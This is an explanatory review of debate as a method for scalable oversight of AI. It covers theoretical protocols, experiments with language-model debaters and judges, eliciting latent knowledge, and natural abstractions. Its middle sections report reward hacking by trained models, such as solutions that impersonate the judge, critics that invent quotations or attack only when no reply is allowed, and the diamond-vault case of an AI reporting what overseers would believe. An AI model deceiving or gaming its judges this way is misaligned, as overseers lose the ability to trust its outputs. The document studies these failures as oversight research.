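In the debate about RSA-2048, Alice claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none from X up to its square root. Bob can say that the first claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that the second is certainly false if the first is true. These probabilities imply that RSA-2048 is certainly not prime, as he said at the start. To gain points, Alice would need to know whether 50% is too high or too low, and she knows no more about that than he does.

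Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, whatever strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy whose probabilities she cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. His strategy takes little more computation than hers, and her guesses about his errors are no better than chance.

The proof has two practical weaknesses. First, it constructs Bob by playing Alice against herself many times, but the construction uses the true answers, so nobody can carry it out. The proof shows only that a good Bob exists, and developers would have to rely on training to find him. Second, Bob's size grows with 2²ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This multiplies his size by about a million for ten subclaims and by about 10⁶⁰ for a hundred. The theorem treats q as fixed, so this factor counts as a constant.

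When Alice is honest, Bob can make her true conclusion seem doubtful by expressing slight doubt about every subclaim. If she offers three true subclaims and he gives each a 90% chance, the chance that all three hold is only about 73%, assuming they are independent.

| How the subclaims support the claim | Probability of the claim implied by Bob's numbers |
|---|---|
| All three have to be true | 72.9% |
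| At least two have to be true | 97.2% |

Bob is off by 10 percentage points on each of three subclaims. His error on the claim is 27 points if the claim needs all three, and less than 3 points if it needs any two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition stable if errors shrink from the subclaims to the claim. Their main theorem requires the claim's probability to be off by less than ε/2 whenever every subclaim's probability is off by less than ε.

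With a stable decomposition, Bob cannot hide a large error about the claim among small errors about the subclaims. If he lied at the start, either his numbers eventually jump towards the truth or the person's verdict contradicts them. In either case, Alice wins more points than she lost in all earlier rounds.

If Alice can also answer every subclaim in her own argument, then at equilibrium she answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly. With ε at 1%, she could still be wrong on almost 4% of them, and the theorem doesn't rule out that these are the most important ones. The result is for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response. Alice has to commit first because the proof builds Bob's strategy out of hers.

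If an honest argument is unstable, Alice may be unable to win with it, but a dishonest Alice still gains nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety.

Alice can make an argument stable if each human judgment in it has enough independent evidence, because she can replace the judgment with a majority vote over that evidence. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If thirty studies use the same faulty data set, they count as thirty votes even though they all share the same error. When Alice relies on voting, safety therefore also depends on the evidence being independent, which someone has to establish by other means.

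### Barnes's reply

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarised the protocol for other alignment researchers. In response, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes also found the title *Avoiding Obfuscation* a bit misleading.

The difficulty in 2020 was that a judge who distrusts every argument that might be obfuscated also rejects honest arguments that are long and fragile. Barnes thought the new protocol did not solve the original examples. A mathematical proof needs every step, so errors accumulate and the proof is not stable.

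Barnes saw two reasons to hope that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice. They might be hard to construct, or debaters might usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. Barnes thought exceptions to the second were easy to find. For example, a model that learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translated text might translate well but have no compact argument that a given translation is right. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* had been more hopeful about this case, suspecting that a debater who lied about such a translation would soon contradict itself.

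The other hope was a protocol that could detect when the debaters would know which branch contains a flaw. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a lemma is true, so they could find a mistake in a primality proof, but nobody can tell in the same way where the factors of RSA-2048 lie. Such a protocol would let judges trust some arguments that are long and fragile. It would not help with correct answers from a model that cannot be supported by any argument people understand.

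Geoffrey Irving agreed with Barnes. He wanted more experiments with human participants and more data sets that probe for obfuscated arguments, because he thought the experiments since 2020 had lacked the statistical power to detect them. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply, and asking whether a method gets the right answer very reliably rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

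Jacob Pfau, another researcher working on debate, questioned Barnes's assessment. Barnes had always seen obfuscated arguments as a problem only for honest debaters. Pfau supposed that most people who worried about them had not, so the result should change their views significantly. The two positions are compatible, since the theorem removes the reward for obfuscating but doesn't help an honest debater whose only argument is long and fragile.

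Pfau also proposed a test of how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, which the judge does not see, and argue about whether it uses a particular other theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the debaters end up arguing about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau did not know what would count as independent evidence on that question.

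Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge, as two copies of one model would. A much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

### Ninety-nine papers

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw or estimate probabilities. In their example, Alice, the AI agent doing social science, claims that a statistical assumption in its paper is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

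Alice says that two thirds of the papers, 66, support the assumption. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he finds a lie about one time in four. If he checks ten, he catches her about 95% of the time.

Now suppose Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption. A single lie would make her claim false, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the protocol, he can instead point out that the claim is too sensitive to individual papers, and Alice loses.

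| Papers Alice says support the claim | Lies she needs if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 1.98 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.88 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.17 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column gives the *fractional block sensitivity* of Alice's argument, written ρ. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them. When she lists 66 papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. One can divide 66 papers into three separate blocks of 17, with 15 papers left over. Fractional block sensitivity also counts partial blocks. It gives each block B a weight w and asks how large the total can be if the blocks containing any one subclaim i have a combined weight of at most 1:

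```
maximise    Σ w(B)            over all sensitive blocks B
subject to  w(B) ≥ 0          for every block B
            Σ w(B) ≤ 1        for every subclaim i, summing over the blocks that contain i
```

For 66 papers the maximum is 66/17, or 3.88. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and every linear program has a counterpart with the same optimal value. Here the counterpart gives a weight t to each subclaim:

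```
minimise    Σ t(i)            over all subclaims i
subject to  t(i) ≥ 0          for every subclaim i
            Σ t(i) ≥ 1        for every sensitive block B, summing over the subclaims in B
```

Bob samples in proportion to the weights in the solution. With 66 papers, each has a weight of 1/17, so he picks among them with equal probability. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block whose weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. If a claim needs all 99 of its subclaims to be true, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself and ρ is 99.

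### From one claim to a tree

The full protocol repeats this step down an argument tree:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims and says which are true. Her answers have to support the claim under a rule that both sides accepted in advance, such as a majority vote.
3. Bob calculates ρ for the split. If it exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the weights from the linear program, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim.
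5. After d rounds, a person judges the subclaim that is left. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

Suppose q is 99, d is 3 and the limit on ρ is 4, so the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If Alice's original answer is wrong, each round has at least a one-in-four chance of moving from one false answer to another, so a single debate catches her with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. Running about 190 debates, each with one human judgment, catches her with 95% probability. An honest Alice whose splits all stay within the limit wins every time.

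This improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. The guarantee holds in the worst case, for each individual question, whereas the 2025 theorem concerned the average over many questions. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice for either debater whatever the other does. Bob uses the same sampling rule against every Alice. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable and tractable as a result.

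However, the new protocol handles exactly the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, so Barnes's objection still applies. If 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, Alice's claim is true but she loses. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because people should distrust any conclusion that rests on many uncertain judgments and would flip if one of them changed. Their argument is reasonable for a literature review, but less so for a proof.

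With ρ limited to 4, Alice may still split a claim into four subclaims that must all be true, because ρ is then exactly 4. After three rounds, such a tree has 64 leaves. A short proof that RSA-2048 is composite might fit in it. The obfuscated argument that RSA-2048 has no smaller factors does not fit, because each leaf would cover more than 10³⁰⁶ possible divisors, too many for a person to judge. The protocol therefore separates the two arguments by size. Barnes and Christiano had already said this would work for small arguments. If a true conclusion depends on a million steps, ρᵈ is also about a million, and sampling does not reduce the work.

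### The best possible protocol for a black box

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker, who sees the whole tree and can ask the oracle m questions. The m questions include those Bob answers himself by predicting a person's judgment.

Suppose that either all 66 papers support the assumption, or 17 do not and those are the 17 the checker is least likely to examine. Each question has at most a 17-in-66 chance of concerning one of those 17, and the two cases look identical until the checker asks about one. In a tree of depth d with a sensitivity of at least ρ at every split, the checker's probability of accepting after m questions can differ between the two cases by at most m/ρᵈ. To be right 95% of the time in both cases, the checker therefore needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions.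 When ρ is 4 and d is 3, that is 58 questions, compared with about 190 in the protocol.

Doubly-efficient debate doesn't escape this limit, although its judge answers only one question. Bob would have to work through all 970,299 leaves himself.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar condition without a second debater. They doubt that two AI systems will have equal abilities and that one will be truthful, so they let a single prover answer the verifier's questions. Their method works if changing a small share ε of the human answers leaves the result the same. The number of human judgments it needs then grows with 1/ε instead of the length of the work. They suggest that developers could make many tasks robust in this way by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

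Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Li and colleagues point out that neither approach is a special case of the other. The single-prover method needs a complete description of the computation at the start, while their protocol lets Alice devise the splits as the debate goes on.

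To go further, researchers would have to know something about human judgment beyond its answers. The 1992 theorem shows how much such knowledge can help, but applying the theorem would require something like reading the code of human judgment, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether weaker knowledge would be enough, and suggest that Bob might be able to exploit the limits of Alice's computing power.

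### Questions the judge cannot understand

The theorems about 99 papers hold for any oracle, even one that gives arbitrary answers, because the researchers define the correct answer at a leaf as whatever the oracle says. Each leaf in the example asks whether a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption. A judge who cannot follow the paper's statistics still has to answer yes or no, and that answer counts as correct under the theory.

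Occasional mistakes by the judge are manageable. If the judge gets one leaf in a hundred wrong, an honest Alice would lose about two of 190 debates and a lying Alice about five, and further debates would help distinguish the two cases.

Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with. A commenter on the 2025 protocol asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. Irving replied that debate speeds up a large evaluation that people could in principle carry out in full. If people's errors make the full evaluation unsafe, debate only reaches the unsafe result sooner, although some protocols might resist certain kinds of error. He was particularly worried about using AI for safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

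*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* assumes that a checkable decomposition exists. The paper models an AI that can answer questions people cannot, but its premise is that a program can work out each of those answers using only human judgments, though this takes some extra steps.

The post gives a general reason to accept it. Human judgment and an AI's thinking are both computations, and a widely held thesis in computer science holds that any computation can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. A person could therefore reproduce whatever the AI does, though perhaps in too many steps to be practical.

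But a judge can verify a computation without understanding its result. Suppose a neural network performs a trillion multiplications to produce one word. A person checking one per second would need more than 30,000 years, while a debate could narrow the dispute to a single multiplication. The judge would then know that the network had produced that word, but not whether the word was correct.

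## Language models as debaters

Brown-Cohen, Li and their colleagues designed their protocols for arguments with thousands or millions of steps. Experiments with language models have mostly used much shorter debates, in which two models exchange a few messages about one answer and a weaker judge decides whether it is right.

### Judges who had not read the story

Researchers can measure whether debate helps only on questions whose answers they already know, so they pick a judge who knows less than the experts and see whether AI help brings the judge up to the experts' level. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes the design that Michael and others used. Debaters argue about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read, and they can quote from it. In the baseline, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong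 one the other half. In 2023 Michael and colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team to debate, and judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues got the same result with language models in 2024, and their judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the same pattern for a model trained by debating itself.

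These judges could not read the text, so a debater could help them with a well-chosen quotation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge stronger ones in mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains from debate. According to Michael, they found no gains on exam questions with no source text.

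A wider gap in ability also makes oversight harder. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in four games: a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for back doors in code, and a war game. They gave the models Elo ratings, as used in chess. For a given gap in ratings, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in every game as the overseen model grew stronger relative to its overseer.

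### A critic for code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues withhold no information from the judge. One model proposes a solution, and a copy of that model acts as critic, saying whether it agrees. The two argue for two rounds, and a weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, the proposer defends its solution alone. The tasks are 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

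Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 74% of the time but has a macro-F1 of about 43%.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
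| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where debate helped, it mainly kept judges from approving wrong solutions. For example, a critic could name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could check that one case. This is close to what Irving and colleagues hoped for in 2018, because one small claim is enough to settle the question.

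Elasky and colleagues explain the two failures by arguing that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

The critic's first message produced the entire gain, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. A simpler prompt reduced the gain for the largest Qwen pair to 7.3 points. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues could not rule out that the judges' general ability explained the split. In June they added mathematics problems and rewrote their blog post on the work, *When does debate help a weak judge*, to say that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability.

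The models also did not have to compete, since the critic could agree with the proposer and neither was rewarded for winning. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge* called the format "a scaffolded grader", and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial.

### Experts who may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, moved further from adversarial debate. They collected 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to an expert-level exam question and exactly one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B.

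In the debates, each expert had to defend its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the experts looked for the premise or step on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. Jiang and colleagues also tried showing the judge two arguments that the experts wrote independently. The table includes two reference points that follow from how the researchers chose the questions.

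| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Tossing a coin between the experts | 50% |
| Two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always following the more accurate expert in each pair | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than chance here. Disagreement resolution beat it in 10 of 12 comparisons. On average, disagreement resolution did slightly worse than following the better expert, though a judge would not know in advance which expert that was.

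Disagreement resolution also left the judge with almost nothing to decide. The experts ended in agreement in 607 cases, and GPT-4o mini, the judge, accepted their answer in 605 of them, even when it was wrong. GPT-4o changed its answer especially often. It adopted the other side's answer in 86% of its moves, often giving up a correct one. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

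Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason in good faith, and say that a dishonest model would be a problem for either method. They also tested only finished models and did not train them on the verdicts. Their study is therefore good evidence that cooperating models can pool their information, but little evidence about supervising a model that is trying to mislead the judge.

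### Training against a fixed judge

The 2018 proposal was to train models through debate, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's reward depends on another model's verdict. Reward hacking is when the model learns to raise its reward without getting better at the task.

Kenton and colleagues trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the validation problems itself and stayed fixed during training. The trained model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. The baseline had no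 Bob. A third version rewarded Alice for matching the known answers, which gave a rough upper limit on performance.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only her solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Bob closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit, though that is only two percentage points. The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or Bob, and the judge's written assessments had shrunk from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob in the game, Alice did not develop these habits. Sustained accuracy matters because developers without an answer key would not know when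 to stop training.

In early trials, Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited his criticism to 150 words. The limit also kept him from explaining subtle errors. They think debate training leads players to hack the judge unless developers restrict the players. In another test, they weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and allowing it fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge.

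In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its votes too noisy. This is a problem for debate even in mathematics, because a debater who recognises the truth may still be unable to convince the judge of it.

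Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, trained Qwen3-30B debaters on easier mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solutions improved, but the judge rejected more and more correct ones because the critic learned to call every solution inadequate in strong language. When the critic spoke twice, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final message, when the proposer could no longer reply. Barnes and Christiano had worried about an opponent who insists that a sound argument contains a mistake without showing where. This critic made such claims crudely, about solutions short enough for a good judge to check. The published results come from one training run per setup.

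### Why an opponent helps

The gains from debate need not come from breaking an argument into steps. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reran the 2018 image experiment with stronger baselines. With a fixed judge, accuracy under consultancy fell as the adviser became more capable, while accuracy under debate stayed flat. But debate barely beat combining the judge's own guesses from several random selections of pixels. The opponent seemed mostly to prevent reward hacking. It did not seem to let the judge settle a wider range of questions, which the comparison with PSPACE suggests debate should do.

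It is also unclear how much training the opponent needs. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* replaces training with a method that needs less compute. It samples 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, then favours those that do best with the judge. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but favouring stronger criticisms made no measurable difference on the paper's 28 questions. Kenton and colleagues, however, found in preliminary trials that a critic who did not train alongside Alice was no better than no critic. Selecting among a few dozen samples puts much less pressure on a judge than reinforcement learning does, which may explain the disagreement.

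### Teaching a judge a concept

Most of these judges lacked information or skill. The first had not read the story being debated, and the later ones were less skilled at tasks they could understand. The small judges in Jiang and colleagues' study may also have lacked concepts from graduate-level science, but the study could not distinguish this from a general lack of ability. People already knew the answers to all the questions and could state them in familiar terms. The experiments therefore do not show whether a judge can follow an argument that depends on a concept the judge lacks.

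Kenton and colleagues say that their judge and debaters had similar architectures and training data, and that the gap between people and superhuman AI may produce different failures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that weaker models used as judges may be too weak to reason about the arguments at all, or weak in ways that people are not.

To test for a missing concept, researchers would need a judge who lacks a concept the debaters use, a chance for the debaters to teach it, and an answer that someone can establish without trusting either debater. In a toy version, a player starts with the number 1 and can double it or subtract 3 as often as they like, and the question is whether they can ever reach 0.

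Starting from 1, no sequence of doubling and subtracting 3 can reach 0. Dividing 1 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1. Doubling a number turns a remainder of 1 into 2 and a remainder of 2 into 1, and subtracting 3 changes nothing, so the remainder is never 0. A judge who has never heard of remainders can check any list of moves, but the dishonest debater can always say that a longer list would work. The honest debater has to teach remainders in a few sentences, but the dishonest one can teach a concept too, for example by explaining that doubling always gives an even number and that 0 is even, so 0 must be reachable.

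Researchers could compare judges whose debaters are allowed to explain remainders with judges whose debaters are not. Afterwards, each judge would solve two new puzzles alone, one in which the player subtracts 4 instead of 3 and one in which the player subtracts 5. The player can reach 0 in the first puzzle, by going from 1 to 2 to 4 to 0, but not in the second. A judge who gets both right has probably learned the concept, while one who was right only in the debate may just have believed the more convincing speaker.

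A language model would be a poor judge in this experiment, because it has almost certainly read about remainders. Researchers would have to invent a concept or keep an existing one out of the judge's training data. They could test human judges beforehand, as Barnes and colleagues did in 2020 to exclude people who already knew too much physics. The correct answer is harder to supply outside a toy problem. If only the AI has the concept, people need other evidence of who was right, such as how well each debater predicted the result of an experiment.

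### What a good human study would look like

Barnes's standard, that well-trained judges should reach the right answer very reliably, also changes how large a study has to be. Researchers looking for small improvements over a baseline need many judgments, which pushes them towards quick, shallow ones. A study needs about 1,500 judgments per method to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 65%. By contrast, 59 careful debates with no wrong verdicts are enough to rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence.

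Large online studies are useful for finding weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story. Devices such as jargon and padding moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The team behind the 2020 physics debates aimed for more than 90%. These participants had little training and expected to spend about 15 minutes on the task, so the results are better evidence about casual judges than about the kind Barnes has in mind.

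### The untested problem of obfuscated arguments

No experiment with language models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested directly for obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues say the concern "does not directly apply" to their protocol. Kenton and colleagues' debates had two or three turns about one complete solution, so no one had to choose a branch of an argument tree.

The closest attempt used prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with such arguments. They left open how to build their recommendations into training experiments with language models. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tried the protocol with Llama models of one to eight billion parameters on questions about long stories. A larger model replaced the human judge in the last round.

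Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover behaved almost as it had before training. In one transcript the subclaims drifted from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach. They also acknowledge that their models were small and their trees shallow, which makes the failure weak evidence against the protocol.

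They did not build a test with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. They recommend doing so only once training works, with deep trees and branches that differ greatly in how hard they are to check. Arcadia Alignment plans to study protocols that split problems into simpler claims.

Such a test needs a mistake that the debaters can't easily find, and hiding one in a long argument doesn't guarantee that. Researchers could give the argument to a fresh copy of the model that wrote it and measure how often the copy finds the mistake as the argument gets longer. If the copy eventually does no better than someone checking steps at random, an honest debater with the same abilities would be as stuck as Barnes was over the two pipes.

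## The natural abstraction hypothesis and the guarded diamond

An honest debater who finds a flaw still has to describe it to the judge. This was easy in the experiments with language models, because people already had words for everything in dispute. An AI system that learns about the world on its own may use different concepts from ours. The set of concepts a person or model uses to represent the world is called its ontology, and alignment researchers disagree about how much the ontologies of people and advanced AI systems will differ.

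### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, presents a well-known thought experiment on this question. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and mechanical defences. People can see the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the defences. The system chooses its actions using two components. A predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and works out what the camera would show. A search program then looks for a sequence whose predicted video people would approve of.

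Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. The video shows the diamond on its pedestal if the defences stop a thief, but also if a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen with a picture of it in front of the camera. The search program treats the two outcomes as equally good.

The predictor's calculations must represent the screen somewhere, since the predictor could not otherwise have worked out what the camera would show. People could use this information without understanding how the theft worked. A truthful answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?" would be enough for them to reject the plan.

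To get such answers, developers could train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's calculations and reply in ordinary language. But they can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond and describes it in human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

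| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond from behind a screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

In Christiano and colleagues' terms, the direct translator gives the answer a person should believe, and the human simulator gives the answer a person would believe. The two differ only in the last row. Developers cannot train on cases like that one because they would get the answer wrong. If they include a few by accident, they will mislabel them, and the human simulator will fit the training data better than the direct translator because it makes the same mistakes.

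Debate has a similar weakness, because a debater can win by saying whatever the judge will accept. An opponent can counter this by pointing out the screen, and the judge knows what a screen is. It is less clear what the opponent could say if its model of the world contained nothing that closely matched a screen or a diamond.

In a mild mismatch, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The translator then only has to find the point where the diamond is and look up which of these places contains that point. Translation is harder if the predictor's model contains only atoms, or only the fields that physicists use to describe them. Christiano and colleagues thought it was useful to imagine an AI system that reasons entirely in terms of exotic physics, but unlikely that one would.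 A system might also reason at a higher level than people do, forecasting events from principles about how ideas spread through society without representing what any individual wants.

They worried most about messy mismatches, in which people would not recognise the AI system's internal categories as concepts at all. Researchers who looked inside the language models of 2021 recognised some of the structures they found and failed to recognise many others. The unrecognised structures could have been familiar concepts that nobody had identified yet, or ways of thinking with no short explanation.

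### Wentworth's three claims

John Wentworth, who was so pessimistic about dividing up intellectual work, is much more hopeful about concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis is his reason. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits it into three claims:

1. For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
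2. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Many different kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear, for example, contains a huge number of vibrating atoms, but you need only its angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. A sled's speed could in principle depend on the phase of the moon or a curse on the hill, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen variables gets the same speed every time.

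Wentworth's main explanation for this is chaos. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions and speeds grow until nobody can predict where any ball will be. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box do not change, so they are all anyone can use to predict the box's later behaviour. An alien or an AI system forecasting the pressure on the walls would need the same few numbers.

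Wentworth regards the first two claims as empirical and hopes to support the third partly with theorems. If all three are true, direct translation would be manageable, because the predictor's model would already contain something close to the human concept of a diamond.

### Natural latents and a biased coin

The current mathematical candidate for a shared concept is the natural latent. A latent variable is something that an observer does not see directly but uses to explain what they do see, such as the temperature of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a natural latent Λ over two observations X₁ and X₂ by two conditions:

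```
Mediation:    P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
Redundancy:   Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)   for some functions f₁ and f₂
```

Mediation means that once you know Λ, X₁ gives you no further information about X₂. Redundancy means that you can work out Λ from either X₁ or X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in any part of the container, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the molecules at one end by examining those at the other.

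Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and someone flips it 1,000 times. One observer sees the first 500 flips, and another sees the last 500. The share of heads in 500 flips typically differs from the coin's true bias by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02. The first observer might count 352 heads and estimate the bias at 0.704, and the second might count 343 and estimate it at 0.686. They saw no flips in common, but both estimated the bias to within the margin of error, so the bias is approximately redundant.

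The bias also mediates between the two halves. Someone who knows that it is 0.7 expects about 350 heads in the second half, give or take 10, whatever happened in the first. The first half helps predict the second only for someone who does not know the bias. A person who considers every bias equally likely should at first consider every number of heads from 0 to 500 equally likely in the second half, but after seeing 352 in the first half they should expect a similar number in the second.

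Other summaries of the flips meet only one condition:

| Summary | Does it explain why the halves resemble each other? | Can an observer recover it from either half? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Yes, to within about 0.02 |
| A full record of the first 500 flips | Yes | No, only from the first half |
| Whether the coin favours heads or tails | Only partly | Yes, unless the bias is close to 0.5 |

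Meeting one condition more closely can make the other harder to meet. If the observers round their estimates to the nearest tenth, they will agree about 97% of the time on a coin with a bias of 0.7, but only half the time on one with a bias of 0.75. Rounding also loses information, since a coin recorded as 0.7 could have a bias anywhere from 0.65 to 0.75, and the first half of the flips still helps to narrow this down. The way the flips are grouped matters too, because a single flip reveals very little about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the two halves as two observations, because their error bounds are much looser for 1,000 separate observations.

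### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell asked when one mind can be certain that its concepts carry over into another mind's ontology. Suppose a person explains the flips with a variable Λ′ and an AI system explains them with another variable Λ. The person and the AI system assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and both variables meet the mediation condition. The person knows nothing else about Λ. Wentworth and Lorell proved that the person can be sure that Λ determines Λ′ if and only if Λ′ also meets the redundancy condition.

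The first half of the proof shows that Λ determines Λ′. For any fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ′, so they always equal each other. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Λ′ has only one value for each value of Λ.

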